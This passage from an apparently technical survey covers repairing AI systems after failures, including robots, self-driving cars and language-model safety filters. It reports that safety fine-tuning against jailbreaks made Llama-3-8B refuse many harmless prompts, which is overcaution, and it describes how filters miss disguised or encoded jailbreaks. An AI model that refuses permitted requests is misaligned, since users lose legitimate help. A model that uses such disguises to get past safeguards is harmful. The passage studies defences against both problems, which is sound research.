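The failed interventions are informative because Jia checked that they had an effect. The additional domain data brought the student's gripper movements closer to the teacher's but produced no successes. The upward corrections made the healthy teacher worse, so they were large enough to matter. The minimum on vertical commands removed the downward drift and left grasping intact, but the student did no better than without the minimum, when it succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts. Insufficient lift was the most visible symptom, but correcting it did not fix the failure.

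For the repair that worked, Jia recorded 324 successful runs by the teacher, then trained two copies of the same student with the same settings and number of steps, one with the recordings and one without. The copy trained without them never got above 1 success in 36. Jia used one set of object layouts to choose which saved version of the repaired student to report, then tested that version on layouts that were not in the recordings. It succeeded 18 times in 36, against 17 for the teacher. The downward drift also almost disappeared.

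Even so, the cause is only partly known, because the new data differed from the old in several ways at once. It came from the simulator in which the student would work, contained only successes, and recorded the teacher's choices. Jia favors the explanation that the student had lacked training on the situations it reached, but the experiment can't separate this from the other differences. The experiment also covers only one family of models, one task and one simulator, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how common it is.

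### Searching stored data by similarity

The cheapest way to build a training set from one incident is to search the data the company already has for similar incidents. A network converts a clip of the failure into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. The search returns the stored clips with the closest embeddings, and people or software then label those clips for training.

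The network that made the embeddings determines which clips count as similar, and it usually captures what a scene looks like rather than why a car failed in it. A search from the fire-engine clip might return red lorries, wet streets and other fire engines at night. If the cause is flashing light, a clip of a yellow tow truck with its beacon on would be more useful, but it looks different and may rank far down the list. The search also can't return situations that nobody has recorded.

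Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, instead starts with a hypothesis about why the model failed and searches for clips that test it. By 2022 it had a text search that it said could find thousands of clips of rare conditions, such as a snow-covered tractor, in seconds (Mobileye, 2022). Its newer tool, Meteor, which only the company has described, writes the searches itself. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) report that a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, first describes every clip in about 120 words and scores it for properties such as visibility and rarity. An AI agent then examines each failure and proposes a cause. In their example, the driving model seems to need a visible head, torso and legs to recognise a pedestrian. The agent turns this into searches such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden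 by car hood", and tests the driving model on the clips it finds. If the model's average error on those clips is significantly worse than its overall error, the agent accepts the hypothesis and sends the clips for training.

The aim is to reduce the error in the worst scenario, where ordinary training reduces the average over all driving. In symbols, Mobileye wants the model settings θ that achieve

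min_θ max_s E[loss of θ on variations of scenario s]

Here *s* is a scenario the agent can describe in words, such as a fallen motorcyclist facing traffic, and E is the average over many variations of it. Averaging keeps one mislabelled clip from dominating. Meteor therefore leaves out failures that don't recur in similar clips, but a serious fault can look like a one-off if the archive holds few similar clips.

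Searching by hypothesis avoids the tow-truck problem, provided the hypothesis is right. Meteor's test shows that the retrieved cases are hard, but not that they are hard for the proposed reason. Suppose the model misses 2% of all pedestrians and 9% of those with hidden legs. The hypothesis would pass the test. But if most of the retrieved clips were filmed at night, and the model misses 9% of all pedestrians at night, darkness explains the result just as well. A fairer test would compare pedestrians with hidden legs to pedestrians with visible legs at the same distance and in the same light. Mobileye does not describe such a comparison, and gives no figures for how often the hypotheses prove correct or how much the resulting training improves driving.

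### Reconstructing the scene and varying it

When the archive has too few examples, engineers can use sensor recordings and a proposed cause to rebuild the failure in a simulator. They can then move objects in the scene, alter the lighting and run the system again.

*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a robot arm with little human help. After a failed attempt, a vision-language model looks at matched frames from two cameras and identifies the earliest visible mistake and the conditions behind it. The system then rebuilds the workspace from a smartphone video taken in advance, scans the objects with the robot's wrist camera, and runs the original policy in the reconstruction. If the policy succeeds more than 70% of the time, the reconstruction hasn't reproduced the weakness, so the system rejects it and tries again. After three rejections, it drops the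 diagnosis and varies everything broadly.

Once it accepts a reconstruction, the system varies the conditions named in the diagnosis and keeps the others mostly fixed. It adapts earlier successful movements to the new scenes, then trains the policy on the adapted movements that succeed and the original real data. It then continues training with reinforcement learning in the same scenes. Yu and colleagues tested the retrained policy on a real arm in four tasks, with 20 attempts per task in each setting.

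| Training | Success in original conditions | Success in conditions that had caused failures |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 62.5% | 26.25% |
| One hour of new human demonstrations | 91.25% | 71.25% |
| Simulation with broad variation | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| Simulation varied around the diagnosed failure | 93.75% | 90% |

The bottom two rows differ only in how the system varied the scenes, so the gain of 12.5 points, or 10 more successes in 80 attempts, is evidence that diagnosis helps. Most of the improvement over the original policy came from training on successful examples. With reinforcement learning but no such examples, success in the difficult conditions reached only 32.5%, because the policy rarely happened to make a correct movement it could learn from. In a separate test of repeated repairs by Yu and colleagues, success at placing a cup on a coaster fell from 60% to 50% after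 one round and rose to 90% after the next.

The model's diagnoses matched people's on both the stage and the cause in 69 of 80 failures at the first attempt. On a public set of robot failures, the best of several models identified the right cause only 65% of the time. In two errors that Yu and colleagues show, the model attributed a failure that had begun earlier to a conspicuous later event.

Simulation also carries its builder's assumptions into the training data. With the most training data, the robot hung a cup on a rack in 80% of real attempts but only 20% of simulated ones. This gap weakens the 70% check, because the original policy will fail in an unrealistically hard simulator whatever the diagnosis, and the system will accept a wrong one. The opposite error is possible in the fire-engine case. If the simulator draws flashing lights without the glare they cause in a real lens, the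 car will detect the engine and the engineers will wrongly rule out the detector as the cause.

In replays of recorded traffic, the other road users also don't react to anything the car does differently. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) limits such replays to about the first second after a change, because human drivers take about that long to respond. For longer replays, the builder has to decide how the other drivers behave. If the simulated drivers always give way, the car may learn to depend on it.

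### Generating variants with a language model

Language models can write new situations that vary a failure, using a description or video of the incident instead of a detailed reconstruction. Another model can turn these situations into images or video. Developers also use this method to write variants of attacks on language models.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CorrectAD*, applied it to driving. In their system, GPT-4o chooses a cause from a predefined list, describes the failure in more detail, and writes a request for training data. The system finds existing scenes that match the request, and a video generator uses their layouts to produce new labelled clips. On a public driving dataset, this lowered one planner's collision rate from 0.31% to 0.19%. Ma and colleagues' own reimplementation of a method that only retrieves existing clips reached 0.28%. With a second planner, the rate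 fell only from 0.22% to 0.20%. Both parts of the system seemed to matter, since the rate was 0.31% with generated video but no diagnosis, and 0.29% with diagnosis but no generated video.

The main danger is a plausible but wrong diagnosis. For one rainy scene, the human expert and two versions of the GPT-4o diagnosis all attributed the failure to a slippery road. But this study counts a failure when the planned path comes too close to another object, so tyre grip is irrelevant. Variants based on that diagnosis would include many wet roads but might miss the planner's actual mistake. A fixed list of causes creates a similar problem, because the model can't choose a cause that isn't on it.

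Mobileye combines the two stages. Meteor identifies a failure and its cause, and Genario, introduced in *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), uses them to generate photorealistic scenes with different weather, lighting and obstacles. If Meteor identifies the wrong cause, Genario will generate many scenes based on that mistake. The generated scenes also need correct labels. Fog added to a scene, for example, may completely hide a pedestrian whom the label still marks as visible.

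### Counterexamples

However engineers expand the incident, a network trained only on failures can't learn when the new behaviour should not apply. Suppose they collect 500 clips of fire engines blocking a lane with their lights flashing, and the right action in every clip is to stop. The network could get all 500 right by stopping for flashing lights, for large red vehicles, or for anything that blocks the car's lane. The engineers want only the last of these, but nothing in the clips favours it over the other two.

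Adding two kinds of clips would separate these rules: clips of a fire engine with its lights flashing in a side street, where the car should drive on, and clips of an unlit white van blocking the lane, where it should stop. The most useful counterexamples differ from the failure in only one respect, so that the network can't use another difference, such as the time of day, to tell them apart.

Editing a recorded scene can produce such pairs. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) inserts a hazard into each driving scene and compares a planner's path with and without it. Some planners kept almost the same path and drove into the danger area. Others changed course, but in the wrong direction or by too little, and some avoided the hazard but passed too close. After a repair, the car should therefore take a safe path, not just a different one, when the hazard is there, and its usual path when it isn't.

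### Repairs that can't wait for a diagnosis

A dangerous fault can hurt people before engineers understand it, which is a good argument for acting before the diagnosis is complete, particularly when the action is easy to reverse. After the 2023 fire-engine crash, California's motor-vehicle department asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed to do so immediately (Hetzner, 2023, *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco’s streets*). The smaller fleet meant fewer dangerous encounters while the fault remained. By mid-October, Cruise had updated its software for encounters with emergency vehicles (Dnistran, 2023, *Cruise Robotaxis Upgraded After Fire Truck Crash In San Francisco*).

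Retraining can also work before anyone fully understands the cause, as it did for Jia's robot. But as an emergency measure, it is riskier than limiting the system's operation. It may change behaviour in other situations, and it may hide the failure, which would make the cause harder to find. Engineers can reduce the second risk by keeping the old version and continuing to test it in simulation.

Even a simple emergency rule may depend on an untested guess about the cause. A rule that slows the car near fire engines would do nothing if the car doesn't detect them. Keeping cars away from streets where the fire service reports an emergency would work under all three explanations, as long as the reports arrive in time.

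## How far a repair carries over to new cases

After retraining a system, engineers usually check first that it handles the incident that prompted the repair. Passing this check shows little, because the incident was in the training data. To find out whether the system will handle anything else, they have to test it on cases that differ from the incident, and the meaning of a pass depends on how those cases differ.

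### Four distances for testing a repair

Suppose flashing lights disrupted the detector in the car that hit a parked fire engine at night, and engineers have retrained the detector on scenes with flashing lights. They can test the repair on cases at four levels of similarity to the original crash.

| Distance | Example | How the car could pass for the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same case replayed | The recorded crash scene | It has memorised the scene |
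| Close variant | A similar fire engine, a little further into the lane, in light rain | It stops for large red vehicles |
| Same cause, different appearance | A yellow tow truck with its beacon on | It stops for any flashing light, even in a side street |
| Different cause, same outcome | A fire engine that the car detects but expects to drive off | It brakes for almost everything |

Passing one test doesn't show that the car will pass another that is less like the training clip, because each step away from the clip removes something the car could have relied on. The replay is identical to the clip. A close variant changes the details but keeps the red paint and the shape. The tow truck has neither, so it tests whether the car has learned to cope with flashing lights on a vehicle it hasn't seen before.

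Engineers have no reason to expect better detection to prevent crashes with a different cause, such as a wrong prediction. Testing those cases is still worthwhile, because a crash matters to people on the road whatever its cause. Suppose poor detection causes 60% of the car's crashes into parked emergency vehicles, and wrong predictions cause the other 40%. A repair that prevents 90% of the detection crashes and none of the others reduces the total by 0.6 × 90% = 54%, but a developer who tested only scenes with flashing lights would report a 90% reduction.

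If the car passes tests for failures with a different cause, engineers should suspect that the retraining had a broad effect, such as making the car brake more everywhere. Counterexamples, like the fire engine in a side street, would reveal this.

Engineers can also misjudge how far apart two cases are. They can pick a case with the same cause only if they have diagnosed the cause correctly, and two cases that look almost the same to a person may be far apart for a model. For example, a harmful request to a chatbot means the same thing after it is encoded, but a filter that wasn't trained on that encoding may not detect it.

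### Adapting a filter after one example of each attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how well a repair carries over to variants of an attack. They studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. Developers had not built a model that resisted every jailbreak, so the researchers tested how much developers could achieve by reacting quickly to the first few examples. The models they protected, including GPT-4o, are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

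The study used six published jailbreak strategies. An input filter, itself a small language model, read each prompt before the main model did. The repair worked like this:

1. The developer observes one successful attack from each strategy.
2. A second language model summarises the strategy and writes similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation.
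3. The developer adapts the defence, using the observed attacks, the generated ones and harmless prompts from real users.
4. New attacks then test the defence. Some use the same version of a strategy for harmful requests that were not in the training set. Others use an altered version that the defence has never seen.

The best method was to fine-tune the filter, which means continuing its training on the new examples. This reduced the success rate of attacks by 99.6% for seen versions and 93.6% for unseen ones. That leaves 0.4% of the original success rate for seen versions and 6.4% for unseen ones, a sixteenfold difference that an attacker who can try many times would notice.

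Four other methods carried over less well overall. In one, a language model wrote text patterns that block any prompt containing them. After one example per strategy, these patterns cut the success rate of seen versions more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on unseen versions than the fine-tuned filter did. A pattern matches particular strings, and an attacker can change them. A simple classifier using embeddings also did considerably worse on unseen versions. Showing the filter the five most similar known attacks along with each prompt held up better. The remaining method added a reminder to the user's prompt and sometimes worked better on unseen versions than on seen ones.

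All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues considered the increase acceptable, and it was smallest for the fine-tuned filter. But the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same public collection of chats, and the researchers acknowledge that the filter may have partly adjusted to that collection. Software had also screened the collection to remove inappropriate content. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as one from a novelist whose character is a poisoner.

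Of the four distances, nearly all of this evidence concerns close variants. The unseen versions differ in the details of a strategy, but the defence had already been given an example of every strategy in the test. Nobody held back a whole strategy to test whether examples of five would help with the sixth.

The study also mainly tested repairs to filters, and none of the five methods changed the weights of the model behind the filter. The results show how well a small classifier can generalise from a few attacks, but they don't show that a large model would refuse more reliably after training on the same data.

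### Filters that developers keep retraining

Later work confirms that a filter that catches harmful requests in plain language can miss them in a new disguise. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested an existing filter, LlamaGuard-8B, on 100 harmful prompts in plain language and 300 disguised ones. The filter caught 72% of the plain prompts, but 50%, 20% and 12% of those using three kinds of disguise that were not in its training data.

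One response is to retrain continually. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and Alrashed, 2025) found that detectors trained once eventually fail as attacks change. But universal jailbreaks, which work with any harmful request, changed slowly enough that a detector could keep up by training on its own labels for new data (self-training).

Piet and colleagues also tried a monitor that checks whether a prompt can make a model answer requests already known to be harmful, regardless of what the prompt looks like. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than the trained detectors did, but it caught some new kinds that the continually retrained detector had missed. Checking what an attack does can catch attacks that work the same way but look different, which is where detection based on text patterns is weakest.

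Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a filter that the company Sangfor retrains on failures from live traffic. When staff confirm a new threat, they supply at least 30 examples and a description. Language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The method depends on the kind of threat:

- If the threat is a new disguise, the system works out rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to ordinary requests across ten categories of harm. It also applies them to harmless requests, so that the filter doesn't learn to block the disguise itself.
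- If the threat is a new topic, every harmless example is about the same topic. For gambling, harmful examples ask for help with it and harmless ones might discourage it. The filter can't separate these by topic and has to learn the difference in intent.

The system then adjusts the mix of examples according to the deployed filter's errors. On an unfamiliar topic, a filter tends to err in one direction, blocking nearly everything or nearly nothing, and an even mix of labels may not correct this. When Ming and colleagues reversed the adjustment, the resulting filter performed worse.

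An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's manual process. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without a person taking over. This is good evidence that a company can repair a filter quickly in real use, but weaker evidence that one repair helps with the next threat. The study covers six rounds of retraining and six threats (three disguises and three topics), and the company kept needing new rounds.

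Another approach is to generate new attacks before real attackers find them. *DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains a filter against an attacking system that also evolves. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks, more than any other filter in the comparison. Benchmarks not used in training test a filter on cases further from its training data than new versions of a known attack would. However, the 95.0% figure covers only harmful prompts, so a filter can raise it by blocking more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones.

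### Repeated repair of an AI agent's skills

A developer whose repair fails a test can revise it and try again. Each attempt gives the developer, or the repair software, more information about the same failing case, so later attempts may fit that case too closely. Yi, Qian and colleagues measured this in *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) for AI agents that rewrite their own skills, which are reusable sets of instructions, sometimes with helper code, that an agent looks up when it needs them. The model's weights don't change.

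When the agent proposes a change to a skill, the system runs tests built from the skill's past successes and failures. If the change fails a few of them, the system returns the failing input, the expected behaviour and what went wrong, and asks for a revision. It allows up to three revisions and keeps the tests the same throughout. In a separate comparison, 9% of the revised skills that passed unchanged tests were later found to have broken older behaviour, compared with 24% when the system wrote new tests to suit each revision.

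Yi and colleagues then examined 300 proposed changes using three sets of inputs. The repair process could see only the exposed inputs. Sibling inputs came from related groups of tasks it had not seen. Hidden inputs included rewordings of the exposed ones and some older tasks.

| Revisions before acceptance | Share of cases | Exposed inputs passed | Sibling inputs passed | Hidden inputs passed | Gap between exposed and sibling |
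|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 96.4% | 91.8% | 91.0% | 4.6 points |
| One | 16.4% | 95.6% | 90.2% | 89.7% | 5.4 points |
| Two | 6.1% | 94.1% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 6.1 points |
| Three | 2.2% | 92.8% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 7.2 points |

Yi and colleagues write that the sibling pass rate stays within one to five points of the exposed rate in every round, but in their own figures the gap exceeds five points after any revision. They also write that the system rejects the changes that needed three revisions, but they list those changes as accepted.

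Overfitting would produce the widening gap, but there is another possible explanation. A change reaches a third revision only if it has failed three times, so the bottom row contains the hardest cases, which might have had a large gap however the system repaired them. The row also covers only about seven of the 300 changes. Separating the two explanations would require following the same changes through every revision to see whether their sibling pass rate fell behind as their exposed pass rate rose.

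Even on the less favourable reading, the effect is modest. The gap was already 4.6 points for changes that needed no revision, and only 2.6 points larger for those that needed three. Test design mattered much more. When the tests required an exact match with a recorded answer, skills passed 97.2% of exposed inputs but only 71.0% of hidden ones. With the full method, which used reworded inputs and accepted any equivalent answer, they passed 96.1% of exposed inputs and 90.3% of hidden ones.

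These results concern edits to written instructions. A language model can read an instruction such as "remove duplicates before ranking" and apply it to a new case straight away, but a network that must infer the same rule from examples may generalise differently.

### Training on examples written to fool a model

Researchers have studied this second situation for years by paying people to find a model's mistakes. In adversarial data collection, a worker writes an example, sees the model's answer immediately and usually earns a bonus if the model is wrong. The researchers then train on these examples. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) found that models became more robust over three rounds of this process. But a model that is harder to fool in the same way may not be better at anything else.

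Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 people to write questions about short Wikipedia passages, either while trying to fool one of two models or with no model present. They then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

Training on the adversarial questions usually improved results on other adversarial tests. One model scored six to nine percentage points higher on three such tests than it did after training on ordinary questions. On 12 outside datasets, however, adversarial training usually made results worse. The model BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 after training on ordinary questions, and by more than ten points on six of them. Adding the original training data to both sets of questions narrowed the gap but did not always close it.

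One possible reason is that BERT was better at questions about people and dates, which would have encouraged workers to ask fewer of them. In one comparison of equal-sized sets, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that had fooled the model. A developer who trains only on recorded failures skews the data in the same way, because those records leave out the situations that the system already handles well.

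Kaushik and colleagues also compared training on questions that had fooled the model with training on a random selection of all the questions the same workers had written, including those that failed to fool it. The random selection usually gave better results on earlier adversarial tests and on the outside datasets, so the questions that the model answered correctly were apparently worth keeping.

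That experiment collected only one round of data. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) collected 20. Workers read one of ten passages and wrote statements that either followed from it or didn't. One group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote statements without a model to fool. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, about 7,000 of which passed checking.

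Over the first four rounds, ordinary statements produced the best model, but by round 20 the order had reversed. The model trained on adversarial statements, which workers wrote to fool a model that was repeatedly retrained, scored 84.4% on an expert-written test about the same ten passages, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements. The adversarial statements were also more varied, with more distinct word pairs and less similarity between statements. Each time the researchers retrained the model, the workers' earlier ways of fooling it became less effective, so they had to find new ones.

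The gain did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two outside datasets, all three final models did about as well as the model had before this training. So, at least in this experiment, 20 rounds avoided the harm that Kaushik and colleagues had seen. Both studies used models far smaller than today's, which have learned from much more text before anyone repairs them and may generalise better. The studies' findings about how a collection of failures becomes skewed don't depend on model size, because the skew comes from the people choosing the examples.

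### Four rounds of repair on a shirt-folding robot

*HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example of repeated retraining on failures, in which a team at Horizon Robotics taught a two-armed robot to fold and stack T-shirts. After each round of tests, the team grouped the failures by cause. People then recreated the positions where the robot had failed, varying the shirt, the lighting and the background, and recorded movements, typically two or three seconds long, that brought the robot back on course. The team added these recordings to the training data and repeated the process.

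| Round | Successes in 20 trials | Average progress through the task | Trials that ended before the first fold | Trials that stopped after the fourth fold, before stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (0%) | Not compared here | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 (35%) | Not compared here | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 (50%) | 80.5% | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 (75%) | 81.4% | 3 | 1 |

The rise from 0 to 15 successes in 20 trials can't plausibly be due to chance, though the last step, from 10 to 15, could be. In that step, the success rate rose by 25 points while average progress hardly changed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the repair of failures late in the task, which had reduced average progress only slightly. But new early failures also held the average down. The number of trials that stopped after the fourth fold fell from six to one, but three trials ended almost at once, whereas none had in the previous round. With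 so few trials, we can't tell whether the last repair caused these early failures.

The robot started every trial from the same set of prepared positions, and failures in these trials determined what data the team collected next. The success rates therefore measure performance on cases somewhere between a replay and a close variant. Lin and colleagues did not train a comparison robot on the same amount of ordinary demonstrations, so part of the improvement may come simply from more data.

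The robot remained consistent on plain T-shirts but did worse on other clothes. It often lost its grip on slippery fabrics such as silk, and it had trouble with intricate designs and a wider range of sizes. It also sometimes mistook a half-folded shirt for a crumpled one and began flattening it again.

The report includes a test on new objects, but for a different task, clearing a table. The robot picked up 93.5% of objects that had appeared in training and 97.5% of those that had not. The familiar objects were probably harder because some had awkward shapes. The training data covered more than 200 objects, so the result suggests that varied data helps a robot handle new ones. It doesn't show that the repairs to shirt-folding carried over to new clothes.

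### Conditions that help a repair carry over

Training on varied examples is the best-supported way to make a repair carry over to new cases. Peng and colleagues varied the number of generated attacks but kept the training set the same size, repeating examples where necessary. Averaged over seen and unseen versions, 12% of attacks on the fine-tuned filter succeeded when the training set had no generated attacks, and about 1.3% succeeded when it had the full number. Since the amount of training was equal, the variety of examples must account for most of the difference. Yi and colleagues found a similar effect. Removing reworded inputs from their tests lowered the pass rate on hidden inputs from 90.3% to 81.7%.

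The examples also need to share the cause of the failure. The best evidence is the robot-arm experiment described earlier, in which simulated scenes varied around a diagnosed failure helped more than scenes varied broadly. Broad variation still helped a great deal, so a developer who is unsure of the cause can reasonably start with it.

The argument for counterexamples is strong, but researchers have done less to measure their effect. Ming and colleagues built their method around paired examples, and their test of the adjusted mix shows that the balance between harmful and harmless examples matters. Measuring the value of the pairing itself would require comparing their filter with an otherwise identical one whose harmless training examples are unrelated to the harmful ones.

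The evidence on whether repairs carry over better in larger models is mixed. A model that is too small may learn only a crude rule. In the shirt-folding task, a version of HoloBrain-0 with 1.1 billion parameters succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, and one with 0.2 billion succeeded in 11. But the two versions also differ in design, and the smaller one did better on some simpler tasks. Sangfor's filter has 1.7 billion parameters and outperformed fixed filters of up to 9 billion on the six new threats. Jia's compressed robot policy went from no successes to matching its teacher with no added parameters. In these cases, suitable data made more difference than size.

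Training on reasons as well as answers is the least settled condition. The idea is plausible because a reason can apply to cases that look nothing like the example. Ming and colleagues train their filter to justify each verdict, but the filter's overall success doesn't show how much the justifications contribute. In the experiment by Yi and colleagues, repairs passed 88.6% of hidden inputs when given the violated rule alone and 90.3% when also given the expected answer. The rule evidently provided most of the benefit, though the agent read it as text and did not train on it. Anthropic's comparison of narrow and broad alignment training bears more directly on what happens when a model is trained on the lesson.

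## What retraining on failures can break elsewhere

Retraining a network on a failure can fix new cases of that failure and still cause errors in unrelated situations, because the network uses the same weights for both. The training algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would make the right output more likely in the failure case, then applies those changes without accounting for cases outside the training data. In the roadworks example, weights that respond to orange cones may also respond to orange shopping bags, so strengthening them affects both. Side effects can reach cars on public roads, as when an update to Waymo's prediction software exposed a failure around school buses.

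### Negative flips

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this damage. Suppose a developer runs the same 100 cases through an old model and its replacement.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 87 | 3 |
| Old model wrong | 5 | 5 |

If retraining corrects a model's answers on five of 100 test cases but introduces errors on three others, accuracy can rise from 90% to 92%. The three new errors are called negative flips, and the negative flip rate is their share of all cases, here 3%. A developer who looks only at average accuracy would see the same two-point gain if two cases had improved and none had got worse.

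Yan, Xiong and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). They compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both had 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the pictures, so replacing one with the other would produce a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. A developer who retrains from scratch should therefore expect some flips whatever the new data contains.

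Language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, gave 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and its 8-billion-parameter successor, Qwen3. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but the new model got 365 questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly, or 12% of all the questions. Sheng and Lu report 29% because they divide by the 1,245 questions the old model got right, so their rates aren't comparable with Yan's.

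Some of those 1,245 answers were probably near-guesses, since the flips were concentrated among answers the old model had little confidence in. On school maths problems, where both models did well, only 31 of 1,196 correct answers flipped. These comparisons also involved entirely new versions, so they show how much an average can hide but not how many flips a small repair causes.

### Forgetting

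Training a model on a new task can erase its ability to do old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised training, in which a model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and using software tools, and a robot policy on picking up a can. Then they retested the models on unrelated tasks.

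With reinforcement learning, performance on the old tasks stayed nearly unchanged as the new skill improved. Supervised training improved the new skill about as much but caused substantial forgetting. The difference was greatest in maths, where even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp drop on the old tasks.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, averaged over prompts from the new task:

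KL = Σ π₀(y) × log(π₀(y) / π(y))

Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer *y*, and π(y) is the retrained model's. If the original model gave two answers equally often, a shift to 60:40 gives a divergence of 0.02 and a shift to 90:10 gives 0.51. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence small because it trains on answers the model already gives some of the time, whereas a supervised example may be one the model would almost never have written.

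Shenfeld and colleagues ran a toy experiment to test whether the training method itself mattered. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then continued on digits alone, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even number. A curve based on KL divergence from the original network explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 71% in the language models. When the researchers chose the correct labels that required the smallest departure from the original network, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

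So a developer who repairs a model with written examples may be able to limit the damage by choosing correct answers that the model is already likely to produce. In one comparison, training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning. Neither method helps much if the model almost never succeeds, as with the robot arm described earlier. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models and can't explain why a larger divergence does more damage.

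A model can lose a behaviour in retraining but keep the knowledge behind it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes language models that refuse fewer harmful requests after training on harmless data, although a simple classifier can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' internal activations.

### Replacing one misleading cue with another

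A model may also get the right answer for the wrong reason, and a repair that removes one misleading cue can make the model rely more on another. To study this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a set of pictures in which the task was to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, 95% of the cars had a matching background and 95% had a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant for an urban car or a cow for a country car.

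One repair used background labels to give more weight to the kinds of picture on which the model did worst. The table shows how much lower accuracy was when a cue pointed to the wrong answer than on the usual mix of pictures.

| Misleading cue | Drop after ordinary training | Drop after the background repair |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 14.6 points | 4.2 points |
| Object only | 11.3 points | 26.9 points |
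| Both | 68.5 points | 56.5 points |

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this pattern with a simple mathematical model in which each cue adds evidence for or against an answer. Suppose the shape of the car counts for 2, the background for 3 and the object for 3. If only the object misleads, the total is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, and the system is right. After a repair that makes it ignore the background, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the system is wrong. It gives the object no more weight than before, but it has lost the background cue that helped outweigh the object. When both cues mislead, the repair improves the total from −4 to −1, so the system gets closer to a correct answer on the hardest pictures even as it gets worse on others.

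Alavi found the same effect in a neural network that classified birds pasted onto photographs, where the background and a watermark were both misleading cues. Removing the network's dependence on the background raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4% but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. A developer who reports only worst-group accuracy, or tests only the repaired cue, would miss this damage.

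### Over-correction

If developers give recorded incidents too much weight, the model can start detecting similar incidents where there are none. Suppose a car brakes when its estimate of danger passes a threshold, and retraining makes it brake sooner. The invented figures below are for a million encounters with something near the car's path.

| Version | Collisions | False stops | Extra false stops per further collision prevented |
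|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 | 100 | |
| Brakes sooner | 5 | 3,100 | 200 |
| Brakes much sooner | 2 | 9,100 | 2,000 |

The first change prevents 15 collisions and adds 3,000 false stops, or 200 false stops for each collision prevented. It is worthwhile if a collision is more than 200 times as bad as a false stop, including the false stop's risk that a car behind hits the stopped one.

Suppose a collision is in fact as bad as 1,000 false stops. The first change is then clearly worthwhile, but the second is not, because it prevents three collisions, which justifies 3,000 false stops, and it adds 6,000. A developer who compares the most cautious version only with the old one would still approve it, because it prevents 18 collisions, which justifies 18,000 false stops, and it adds only 9,000. To catch the problem, the developer needs to compare each more cautious version with the one before it.

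Training weights determine how much worse a model treats a missed danger than a false stop, even if no one intends them to. If a developer counts every dangerous example *w* times, a well-trained model will brake when the chance of danger exceeds 1/(1 + *w*). With equal weights, the threshold is 50%. With *w* = 99, it falls to 1%, which is right only if a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false stop.

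For language models, the equivalent of a false stop is refusing a harmless request. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured this on Llama-3-8B, an older model. They collected jailbreaks that sometimes worked on it and trained it on safe replies it had given to the same prompts. In some versions, they added harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, such as by using role-play.

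| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest jailbreaks and as many look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
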